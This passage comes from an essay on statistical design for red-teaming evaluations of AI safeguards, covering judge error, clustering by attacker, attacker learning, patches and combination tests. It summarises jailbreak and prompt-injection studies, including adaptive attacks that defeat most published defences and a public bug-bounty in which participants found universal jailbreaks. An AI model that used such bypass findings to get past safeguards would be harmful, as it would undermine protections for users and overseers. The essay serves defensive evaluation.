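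Beyer and colleagues also reanalysed a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful prompts. An automated judge rated 87.5% of o1's responses safe and 78.9% of Claude's (p ≈ 0.004). Human graders rated 92% and 90% safe (p ≈ 0.38). The judge's figure was therefore about 11 points below the human graders' for Claude, but only about 4.5 points below for o1. Beyer and colleagues add that the original study's overall findings remain sound because it included larger internal evaluations.

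When one success is enough, each repeated attempt gives the judge another chance to mistake a failed attack for a successful one. Nguyen and colleagues sent unchanged requests to a model many times. Every request seemed to succeed when they only checked for refusal phrases, but the success rate was 50% under a stricter automated judge and 42% in their informal manual review. They don't determine how much repetition reveals real weaknesses and how much it merely produces odd responses that the judge misclassifies.

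Repeated verdicts from the same judge add less evidence than their number suggests. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the design effect to repeated verdicts from one language model. If five verdicts on a response have a correlation of 0.6, they are worth about one and a half independent ones (own calculation). The correlation has to be measured among responses with the same true status. Otherwise an accurate judge's verdicts will look correlated simply because they are correct.

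Beyer and colleagues recommend manually checking about 100 responses for each new attack or defence. That would catch large errors but not a bias of two or three percentage points. If 100 failed attacks are checked in each arm and the false positive rate is 5%, the estimated difference in false positive rates between the arms has a margin of error of about plus or minus six points (own calculation). That margin is larger than the improvement the developer hopes for.

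Graders' time is better spent reading every response that the judge flags. If the true attack success rates are 12% and 7%, and the judge recognises 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures, graders would read about 160 transcripts from the two arms' 1,236 attempts (own calculation). They would still need to sample the unflagged responses in each arm, in case the judge misses more successes against one mitigation than the other.

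### Whether e-processes escape the problem

E-processes remain valid when attempts are dependent only if the null hypothesis gives every attack at least a 12% chance of success, regardless of earlier results. Developers usually mean a weaker null hypothesis, that attackers succeed at least 12% of the time on average. Under this weaker null, a red-teamer's early failures are a sign of low skill, and that person's next attempt may be much less than 12% likely to succeed.

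Suppose half of all red-teamers succeed on 24% of their attempts and the other half never succeed. The average success rate is 12%, so the mitigation is no better than the threshold. If the developer picks one red-teamer at random and lets that person continue, there is a 50% chance that the person never succeeds. In that case, the evidence reaches 40 after 67 failures, and the developer makes a false declaration. Milder variation between red-teamers also breaks the guarantee. With 20 attempts per person and a correlation of 0.05 between attempts by the same person, the gambler's expected wealth grows by about 20% with each new red-teamer (own calculation), although a valid e-process can't grow on average when the null is true.

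Guo (2026), in *Evidence-Gated Research*, builds this condition into a method for deciding when a new model should replace the current one. Whenever the null is true, the expected gain from each unit of evidence, given the full history, must not exceed the required margin. If the data are dependent, the unit may have to be a whole block or cluster to meet this condition. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.95 within clusters, a test that counted every row as new evidence falsely crossed its threshold 72.8% of the time. Combining each cluster into one unit reduced this to 1.27%. A red-teamer's attempts would probably be far less correlated, but 0.95 is plausible for trivial variants of one prompt.

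For red-teaming, the developer could place one bet per person. If $\bar x_i$ is the share of red-teamer $i$'s attempts that succeed, the evidence after $G$ people is

$$E_G=\prod_{i=1}^{G}\left[1+\lambda(0.12-\bar x_i)\right],$$

with the bet $\lambda$ fixed in advance between 0 and 1/0.88. This is valid if each new red-teamer's expected share is at least 12% under the null, whatever the earlier ones achieved, and it allows any correlation within a person's attempts. But it is expensive. At a true rate of 7%, with 20 attempts each and a correlation of 0.05, reaching 40 takes about 70 red-teamers and 1,400 attempts, compared with about 270 attempts for the original e-process when attempts are independent (own calculation). The developer can also check the evidence only after a person has finished.

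Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested an anytime-valid monitor on the errors of forecasting models for five real data sets, including weather, electricity and traffic. The monitor was meant to raise an alarm when the pattern changed. Its theory assumes exchangeable data, meaning that the order of the observations carries no information. Under that assumption, at most about seven of 135 runs should have raised an alarm, but all 135 did. The betting method itself was not at fault, because the same software raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs on artificial data that met the assumption. Another kind of anytime-valid detector also raised alarms in all 135 runs.

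The comparison with red-teaming has limits. The monitor's null hypothesis was exchangeability, which real forecast errors violate, so the alarms were correct rejections, but the system wrongly treated them as a need to adapt. Successive forecasts also overlapped in 95 of their 96 values, far more than separate attacks would. The 135 runs were clustered too, because they reused the same data sets and forecasting models with different settings and random seeds. Still, a red team could make a similar mistake by treating every rejected null hypothesis as evidence that the mitigation works.

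Han and Qu recommend testing the complete system on data where the null hypothesis is known to be true. A red team could do this by running the whole procedure on the current safeguard presented under two names. One such comparison provides little information about an error rate of 2.5%, but the developer can reuse its data by randomly swapping the labels for each red-teamer, repeating this thousands of times, and counting how often the procedure selects a winner.

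### Randomising and analysing by red-teamer

If each arm has its own attackers, the developer should assign them at random and treat the person as the unit of analysis. The simplest method is to calculate one success rate per red-teamer, or one difference between arms if everyone attacks both, and compare those figures. The variation between people then gives the right standard error without an estimate of $r$. Hemming, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Interim data monitoring in cluster randomised trials*, warn that estimates of such correlations are often very uncertain at interim looks, so a developer who plans to estimate $r$ after round one and adjust the boundaries may set them poorly.

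Small teams need further care because they provide few clusters. *GYROval* reports that with only 11 to 20 clusters, common corrections for clustering give error rates of 8% to 12% instead of the nominal 5%. *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* found that 64 of 99 published trials risked excess error, mostly because they analysed individuals from fewer than 40 clusters without a small-sample correction. Comparing one figure per cluster avoids that risk but requires a stricter threshold. With ten red-teamers who attack both arms, the final boundary rises from 2.00 to about 2.3 (own calculation).

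With ten red-teamers, an exact test that swaps each person's two results has $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible outcomes, so its smallest p-value is about 0.001. The first O'Brien-Fleming boundary requires about 0.0003, so the test can't reach it even if the candidate does better for every red-teamer. The developer would need at least 12 red-teamers (own calculation).

Recruiting people is the main cost. The next table shows what a single final comparison of 12% with 7% requires for 90% power, assuming a correlation of 0.05 within an arm and 0.03 between arms (own calculations, before any small-sample correction).

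| Arrangement | Design effect | Attempts per arm | Red-teamers in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 1.00 | 717 | – |
| Separate teams, 20 attempts each | 1.95 | 1,400 | 140 |
| Separate teams, 60 attempts each | 3.95 | 2,830 | 96 |
| Same people on both arms, 20 attempts on each | 1.35 | 970 | 49 |
| Same people on both arms, 60 attempts on each | 2.15 | 1,540 | 26 |

Having everyone attack both arms is the best choice if red-teamers are scarce. Some developers may want to start everyone on the current safeguard and move people to the candidate at random times, which trial statisticians call a stepped-wedge design. *Group sequential designs for stepped-wedge cluster randomised trials* (Grayling, Wason and Mander, 2017) shows how to apply error-spending boundaries to this design. But *The need to balance merits and limitations from different disciplines* (de Hoop, van der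 Tweel and colleagues, 2015) points out that interim looks are less efficient in such a trial, because there are few early results on the new treatment.

The developer also has to name the unit of evidence before testing begins. Otherwise it could group the results by person, prompt or attack type and report whichever grouping gives the smallest p-value. Guo simulated a similar problem, where a developer uses test results to pick the best of 64 ineffective candidates and then counts the same results as evidence that it works. False crossings rose from 0.05% to 3.8%, and fell back to 0.06% when the chosen candidate had to pass a test on new data.

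Kaur argues that when an expert adapts each attack to the last response, the whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it includes a hundred probes. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared notes. If 206 independent attempts all fail, the attack success rate is below about 1.4% with 95% confidence. By Kaur's standard, if ten experts make those attempts in ten campaigns and all fail, the developer can conclude only that fewer than about 26% of such campaigns would succeed, at the same confidence level (own calculation).

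## Whether attack success stays comparable from round to round

Adding up results from several rounds assumes that attempts on an arm are identically distributed, meaning that an attack has the same chance of success in round three as in round one. If that chance changes, the total can mislead even when the attempts are independent. Clinical trials can often rely on something close to this assumption, because later patients don't learn from earlier ones. In red-teaming, the chance of success can change between rounds because red-teamers learn from earlier attempts and developers fix the weaknesses they find.

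Attack success can change between rounds for at least four reasons. Attackers may get better at attacking everything, or they may learn the weaknesses of one mitigation. A red team that drops an arm may spend the freed effort on the remaining arms. The developer may also patch a mitigation that has done badly. The standard protection against change over time is a randomised concurrent control, in which each attempt in every round is randomly assigned to the current safeguard or to a mitigation. This corrects well for general improvement in attackers. It corrects for freed effort only if the remaining arms share that effort equally, and it can't correct for patches or for attackers learning one mitigation's weaknesses.

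### Attackers who improve against every arm

Suppose practice raises the attack success rate against the current safeguard from 12% in round one to 16% in round two and 20% in round three, and the rates against a useless mitigation are the same. The expected difference between the two is zero in every round, so the relative test keeps its error rate.

If attack success changes between rounds, pooled results give a fair comparison only when the red team splits its attempts between the arms in the same proportions every round. Suppose the attack success rate against both arms rises from 12% in round one to 20% in round two. The red team makes 300 attempts on the mitigation and 112 on the current safeguard in round one, then reverses the numbers in round two. The pooled success rate is about 14.2% against the mitigation and 17.8% against the current safeguard (own calculation). The mitigation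 looks 3.6 points better only because more of the attempts on it came in round one, when the attackers were less practised. Comparing the arms within each round and then averaging the differences removes this error.

A concurrent control can't ensure that an absolute claim, such as an attack success rate below 10%, will hold after the test. The rate reflects attackers' skill during the test, so if they are still improving when the test ends, next month's rate may be higher.

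### Attackers who learn one mitigation

In the running example, the attackers have probably worked against the current safeguard for months, while every candidate is new to them. Each candidate therefore starts with an advantage that will shrink as the attackers learn how to attack it. We can't detect this change from the control arm, because the attackers learned how to attack the current safeguard long before the test.

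Adapting attacks to a defence can greatly increase their success rate. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but most had rates above 90% under the adapted attacks. For two defences that rely on carefully arranged prompts, the rate rose from as low as 1% with a fixed set of attacks to above 95%. For a model trained to resist injected instructions, it rose from 2% to 96%. For a defence that depends partly on a hidden check, the rate was 76% when the attacker knew nothing about it and 95% when the attacker knew its design.

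These figures overstate the effect of learning alone in the running example, because an adaptive attacker refines an attack over many tries, while the 12% and 7% are one-shot rates. Nasr and colleagues also warn that their rates aren't comparable across defences, since they tested them on different tasks. But they observe that the defences that stop almost everything in a public benchmark often turn out to be some of the weakest against new attacks, so a rule that eliminates arms on early results could keep a defence that later attacks break easily.

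Suppose mitigation A lets through 4% of attacks until attackers understand it and 15% afterwards, while mitigation B lets through a steady 8%. If attackers need two rounds to understand A, it will rank ahead of B about 95% of the time after round one and 99% after round two (own calculation). More attempts in those rounds would make this wrong ranking even more likely. By the time A's rate rises to 15%, the red team has dropped B, and adjusting the final boundary can't return it to the comparison.

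Automated attackers can learn during a test too. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, built a program that uses each result to decide what to try next, returning to kinds of risk that have already produced failures. The program found more failures than a replay of fixed prompts against every system for which they had a baseline. They stress that its failure rates don't estimate how common failures are in deployment, because it concentrates on weaknesses it has already found. If a red team kept such a program's memory between rounds, the failure rates in rounds one and three would measure different things. Clearing the memory before each round would make the rounds comparable, but the mitigation would then never be tested against an attacker that used what it had learned in earlier rounds.

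### A survivor that fails in the last round

Suppose 25 of 206 attacks succeed against the current safeguard in every round. The mitigation that survives to the end lets through 4 attacks in round one, 8 in round two and 31 in round three. The table shows each method's result. The last column is the e-process for the claim that the attack success rate against the survivor is below 12%, with its usual threshold of 40 (own calculations).

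| Round | Current safeguard | Survivor | z for this round alone | z for all rounds so far | E-process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 8,200 |
| 2 | 25 | 8 | 3.1 | 5.0 | 6.2 million |
| 3 | 25 | 31 | −0.9 | 3.1 | 5,400 |

The final z of 3.1 is well above the O'Brien-Fleming boundary of 2.00, and also above the stricter 2.30 that corrects for dropping arms. Across all rounds, 43 of 618 attacks succeeded against the survivor, the same as in the earlier example of a successful test. But in the last round, attacks succeeded more often against the survivor (15%) than against the current safeguard (12%). The 95% confidence interval for the survivor's improvement in that round runs from −9.5 to 3.7 percentage points, which excludes the five-point improvement the developer hoped for (own calculation).

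The boundary is sound. It limits how often luck produces a high z when the two safeguards are equally good in every round, and in the first two rounds they clearly weren't. The steady 25 suggests that the attackers found something that works against the survivor, rather than becoming better in general.

A developer that allows early stopping might never see the disastrous third-round result. After round two, the survivor's z of 5.0 is above the boundary of 2.45, so the developer would stop the test and declare the mitigation better. The third round happens only if the plan has a single test at the end or the developer continues anyway.

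The e-process crosses its threshold even sooner, by the 110th attempt at the latest, and the final round doesn't bring it back below 40. The rejection is formally correct, because the chance of success was evidently far below 12% in round one. But a good first round can't support the claim the developer wants to make, that the mitigation will hold up against attackers who have had time to study it. An e-process restarted in round three would end below 0.001 (own calculation).

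The developer could test whether the rounds agree. This would catch the example above, since a constant success rate would produce counts as uneven as 4, 8 and 31 less than once in a million tests (own calculation). Milder changes are harder to detect. Suppose a mitigation is five points better than the current safeguard for two rounds and loses the whole advantage in the third. It would still pass a single final test at 2.00 about 47% of the time, while a test for a fading advantage, at the one-sided 5% level, would detect the change only 37% of the time (own calculations).

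Kunz, Jörgens and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical trials impacted by the COVID-19 pandemic*, cite the European regulator's expectation that adaptive trials plan in advance how to check whether results from different stages agree. They prefer a reasoned argument that the stages are similar enough to combine over a formal test, because such tests can greatly reduce a trial's power even when the stages do agree. Few red teams could make that argument convincingly after their attackers have had two rounds of practice.

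### Effort freed by dropping an arm

In the running example, the number of attempts halves by the last round as arms drop out. A red team with a fixed staff would probably still work the same hours, so attackers would have twice as long to prepare each attempt.

If red-teamers divide the time freed by dropping mitigations equally between the survivor and the current safeguard, the concurrent control cancels much of the effect, although extra hours probably help more against the less familiar system. Dividing the time unequally distorts the comparison more. Suppose everyone who had been attacking the dropped mitigations moves to the current safeguard and raises its attack success rate from 12% to 16% in the last round, while the rate against a useless mitigation stays at 12%. The useless mitigation would then pass the final boundary of 2.00 about 10% of the time instead of 2.3% (own calculation).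 If they all moved to the survivor instead, a good mitigation would be more likely to fail.

Red teamers can pass knowledge between arms without switching arms themselves, and an attack developed against B may also work on A. Statisticians call this problem interference. It weakens the earlier argument that dropping arms can't raise the pairwise error rate. That argument assumed that A's results would be the same if the red team kept every arm, which is false if dropping B changes how people attack A. The error guarantee then requires that a useless A remain no better than the current safeguard in every later round, whichever arms the red team drops.

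This conflicts with the advice to have the same people attack every arm, because shared attackers carry tricks from one arm to another. Using separate teams that don't talk to each other reduces this interference but requires several times as many people. For most developers, the better compromise seems to be sharing attackers and randomizing the order of the arms. The comparison will still be biased if tricks learned on the candidate help more against the current safeguard than the other way around.

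### Patches between rounds

A patch changes the mitigation, so results from before and after it come from different systems. In clinical trial terms, the patch changes the estimand, the quantity a study is meant to estimate. Kunz and colleagues say that pooling data from parts of a trial with different estimands gives no meaningful estimate. A concurrent control can't fix this, because the change is in the mitigation arm.

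Anthropic's first study of its classifiers shows how easily this can happen. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had people attack a prototype for an estimated 4,720 hours. The 183 active participants tried to find a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten dangerous questions, and none of their 113 reports succeeded on all ten. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable. The researchers then built a revised version with looser thresholds, a much longer list of permitted content and a smaller underlying model. The revised version had a false-positive rate of about 1.7% on ordinary traffic.

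The revised version let through even fewer attacks than the prototype when they tested it automatically on a random tenth of the queries from the red-teaming programme. They caution that this result may not be fully representative, because red-teamers "did not specifically target this system". The red-teamers wrote those queries while looking for holes in the prototype, so if the looser thresholds opened new holes, few of the queries would have been aimed at them.

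The researchers tested a further version, which covered chemical weapons, on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts that included many of the most effective known attacks. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against the unguarded model and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers, which is good evidence of an improvement against known kinds of attack. This test isn't a continuation of the 4,720 hours of red-teaming, which tested a different and much stricter system.

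### Changes in the exercise itself

Rounds can also differ because the organisers change the rules. Cunningham and colleagues reported vulnerability rates per thousand queries for four classifier systems. These rates are comparable only if a query's chance of finding a vulnerability stays the same throughout the campaign.

Suppose attackers find nothing in their first 100,000 queries, while they learn how a system behaves, and then find 0.02 vulnerabilities per thousand queries. The average rate would be 0.017 per thousand over 695,000 queries, the length of the longest of the four campaigns, but 0.010 over 198,000, the length of the shortest (own calculation). The same system would look about 40% better only because its campaign ended sooner. The bias goes the other way if attackers find the easy vulnerabilities first and then stop finding more. A slow start is plausible, because attackers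 took 30 hours to find the only high-risk vulnerability in the shortest campaign, which tested the production system.

The organisers also changed the conditions before testing the last two systems. They replaced four of the eight target questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, shifted rewards towards more universal attacks, and gave red-teamers sample questions with the scoring criteria. Most of these sensible changes should make attacks more effective, which makes the later systems' lower rates more encouraging, but nobody knows how much each change mattered.

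Comparing only systems tested under the same protocol avoids this problem but leaves very little evidence. If the exchange classifier and the previous generation were equally vulnerable per query, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about 25% of the time. For the production system against the two-stage cascade, the figure is about 51% (own calculations).

Even the wording of red-teaming instructions can change attack success rates by more than the difference a developer hopes to detect. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) rewrote instructions from five real exercises to cover three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. One automated attacker followed each of the 45 versions against five models, which gave 20,812 usable results. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included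 examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they didn't. Short and long instructions both led to higher success rates than medium ones.

The figures for examples and definitions are less reliable than they look. Both features came with the original five texts, so a text with examples may have worked better for some other reason. The attackers were programs, and people may respond differently. Still, the seven-point gap is larger than the five-point improvement in the running example. A red team that adds examples of successful attacks to its instructions after round one, as many would, could raise the attack success rate by more than the mitigation lowers it.

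Giving every arm the same new instructions accounts for their general effect, but the comparison may still be unfair because instructions can affect attack success differently on different systems. Against one heavily guarded model, attacks involving physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named only the broad category and about 5% when they were more specific. Across all five models, attacks involving psychological harm succeeded most often under the most specific instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues conclude that exercises with different instructions are not comparable. For a staged test, this means fixing the instructions before round one, or at least changing them for all arms at once and reporting the rounds separately.

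### Combination tests

Combination tests can handle many changes of design between rounds. Instead of pooling all attempts, the analyst calculates a separate result from each round's new data and combines them with a formula chosen in advance. One common formula, for two rounds, is

$$Z = w_1 Z_1 + w_2 Z_2, \qquad w_1^2 + w_2^2 = 1,$$

where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the test statistics from the separate rounds and the developer fixes the weights before the first attack.

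With equal weights and a threshold of 1.96, the mitigation passes if $Z_2$ is at least $2.77 - Z_1$. In the original running example, 13 attacks succeeded against mitigation A in round one and its z was 2.04, so it would need a z of only 0.73 in a second and final round. A mitigation no better than the current safeguard would achieve that 23% of the time (own calculation). This probability is the conditional error, the chance of a false declaration given the first-round result. It would be close to zero after a poor first round, and it averages 2.5% over all the first rounds that such a mitigation might have.

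The second round can take any form as long as its own test is valid. Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, state the condition in terms of p-values. If the null hypothesis is true, then whatever happened in round one, the second p-value must satisfy

$$P(P_2 \le u \mid P_1) \le u \quad \text{for every } u \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

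After seeing the round-one results, the developer can decide to double the number of attempts, recruit better attackers or buy a more accurate judge. None of these changes makes a useless mitigation more likely to get a small p-value from new data, provided they apply equally to both arms. The developer can also replace the second round with another two-round test run at the 23% level, and repeat this as often as it likes.

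When there are several mitigations, the correction for picking the best applies to the first-round result. *Improving the Power of Economic Experiments Using Adaptive Designs* (2021) does this with closed testing, combining Dunnett-corrected p-values from the first round with new ones from the second. If mitigation A had the best of three first-round results, the correction would reduce its z from 2.04 to about 1.62. If only A continues, it needs a second-round z of 1.15 with the correction, compared with 0.73 without it (own calculation).

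These tests are closely related to e-processes. Brannath and Fischer show that any such design can be rewritten as a product of bets. In the example, the first bet returns $0.232/0.025$, or about 9.3, and a successful second round multiplies this by $1/0.232$, or about 4.3, to give exactly the familiar threshold of 40. The main difference is that combination tests are designed to use the whole 2.5% by a definite end, whereas e-processes allow testing to continue.

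They also share the limitation that rejecting the combined null hypothesis shows the mitigation was better than the current safeguard in at least one round, but not in which one. A combination test that weights the three rounds of the failure example equally gives a z of about 3.6, even higher than the pooled 3.1 (own calculation).

Suppose the original mitigation gets a z of 3.0 in round one, the developer patches it, and the patched version gets a z of 0 in round two. The combined statistic is $3.0/\sqrt{2}$, or 2.12, which passes. This shows that at least one of the two versions was better than the current safeguard, but all the evidence came from the original version, and the developer plans to deploy the patched one.

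Drug regulators have the same worry. Bretz, Rantell and Koch warn in their presentation *Development of the ICH E20 guideline on adaptive designs in clinical trials* that rejecting a global null hypothesis across all stages may not establish a convincing effect after some design changes. They want reassurance that the effect still concerns the same kind of patients under similar conditions. The draft guideline covers only changes that the sponsor planned for, according to RAPS's *ICH releases E20 guideline to assist sponsors*, so a patch written in response to a recent jailbreak would be hard to fit into it.

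The fixed weights can also overweight early attempts, when the attackers know least about the mitigation. If round one has 206 attempts per arm and round two has 824, equal weights give each round-one attempt twice the influence of a round-two attempt. A developer could instead give most of the weight to the last round. With squared weights of 10%, 10% and 80%, the survivor in the failure example gets a z of about 1.48 and fails, but power drops from about 85% to 75% for a mitigation with a steady rate of 7% (own calculations). That loss seems acceptable, although a very strong first round could still outweigh a mediocre last one.

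### How well the remedies work

Freezing every mitigation for the whole test solves the problem of patches, but it doesn't stop attackers from learning. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week attacking a model guarded by a fixed set of classifiers. Anthropic reported 339 participants and about 3,700 hours of effort. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, so a test that ended then would have recorded no complete successes. Four people succeeded on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a jailbreak that Anthropic considered universal.

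Learning probably explains much of this, but Anthropic had also announced cash prizes on the third day, so stronger incentives may have contributed. The demo was harder on the classifiers than real use because attackers could learn from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, and because Anthropic didn't repair weaknesses as they appeared, though it would in practice. A test with fixed defences may therefore be too pessimistic for a developer that relies on rapid repair. That developer would need to test the whole repair process over repeated campaigns, counting each campaign as one observation, which would take far more effort than three rounds.

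Equalising effort across arms takes little work and is clearly worthwhile, but the developer has to decide what to equalise. Attackers can make the same number of attempts on each arm after unequal preparation, and equalising hours during the test doesn't account for the months they have already spent on the current safeguard. Giving them uncounted practice on each candidate before round one would reduce the advantage that candidates get from being unfamiliar. When the red team drops an arm, it should either release the people who attacked it or divide their hours equally among the remaining arms, including the current safeguard.

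A patched mitigation is best treated as a new arm. It starts with no attempts, and the developer compares it only with attacks on the current safeguard from the same rounds. *Methodological Aspects of Multi-arm Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Abery, 2020) develops a method for adding an arm to a running trial by recalculating the conditional error. The method controls the type I error rate and performs particularly well when the trial has already dropped promising treatments.

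A simpler method works with a Bonferroni correction. If the developer retires the old version when releasing the patch, the new version can take over whatever remains of the old one's 0.83% share of the permitted error, but none of its evidence. Starting late reduces power. With a true rate of 7% and one test at the end, a mitigation would pass about 73% of the time if it entered in round one, 52% if it entered in round two, and 25% if it entered in round three (own calculations, ignoring the chance of elimination). A developer that expects to patch should therefore plan a longer final round.

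*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to a filter controlled by written instructions. A program repeatedly rewrites the instructions to block more attacks or fewer harmless requests, and each rewrite needs its own upper limit on the share of missed attacks. The program first checks a rewrite on training data, and tests it on a protected set of attacks only if it looks good enough. When the two sets disagree, the program receives a deliberately coarse answer from the protected set. Each disagreement uses up part of an allowance, and the search stops when the allowance runs out. This lets the program test many versions on the same attacks without tuning the instructions to them.

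In tests on four datasets, the selected instructions stayed within the permitted share of missed attacks. Replaying stored attacks like this would give a red team a low-effort first check on a patch. But the guarantee applies only if future attacks come from the same distribution as the stored ones, and an attacker who studies the patched version will produce attacks that aren't in the stored set.

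The last remedy is to require the survivor to pass in the final round alone. This would reject the mitigation in the failure example, and the resulting claim would apply to the most experienced attackers in the test. However, the final round's 206 attempts per arm are far too few. A mitigation with a steady attack success rate of 7% would reach a z of 1.96 only about 41% of the time. Even at a lax 10% significance level, about a third of such mitigations would fail. Requiring only that the survivor do better than the current safeguard would reject about 4% of them, but it would also pass half of the mitigations that have lost their whole advantage (own calculations).

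Meeting the requirement with 90% power takes 717 attempts per arm in the last round, the same number as a fresh test of a mitigation chosen separately. The earlier rounds then contribute only the choice of survivor and the attackers' experience to the final claim. The developer should keep the same attackers or brief new ones thoroughly, because attackers who have never seen the mitigation would restore the head start that the requirement is meant to remove.
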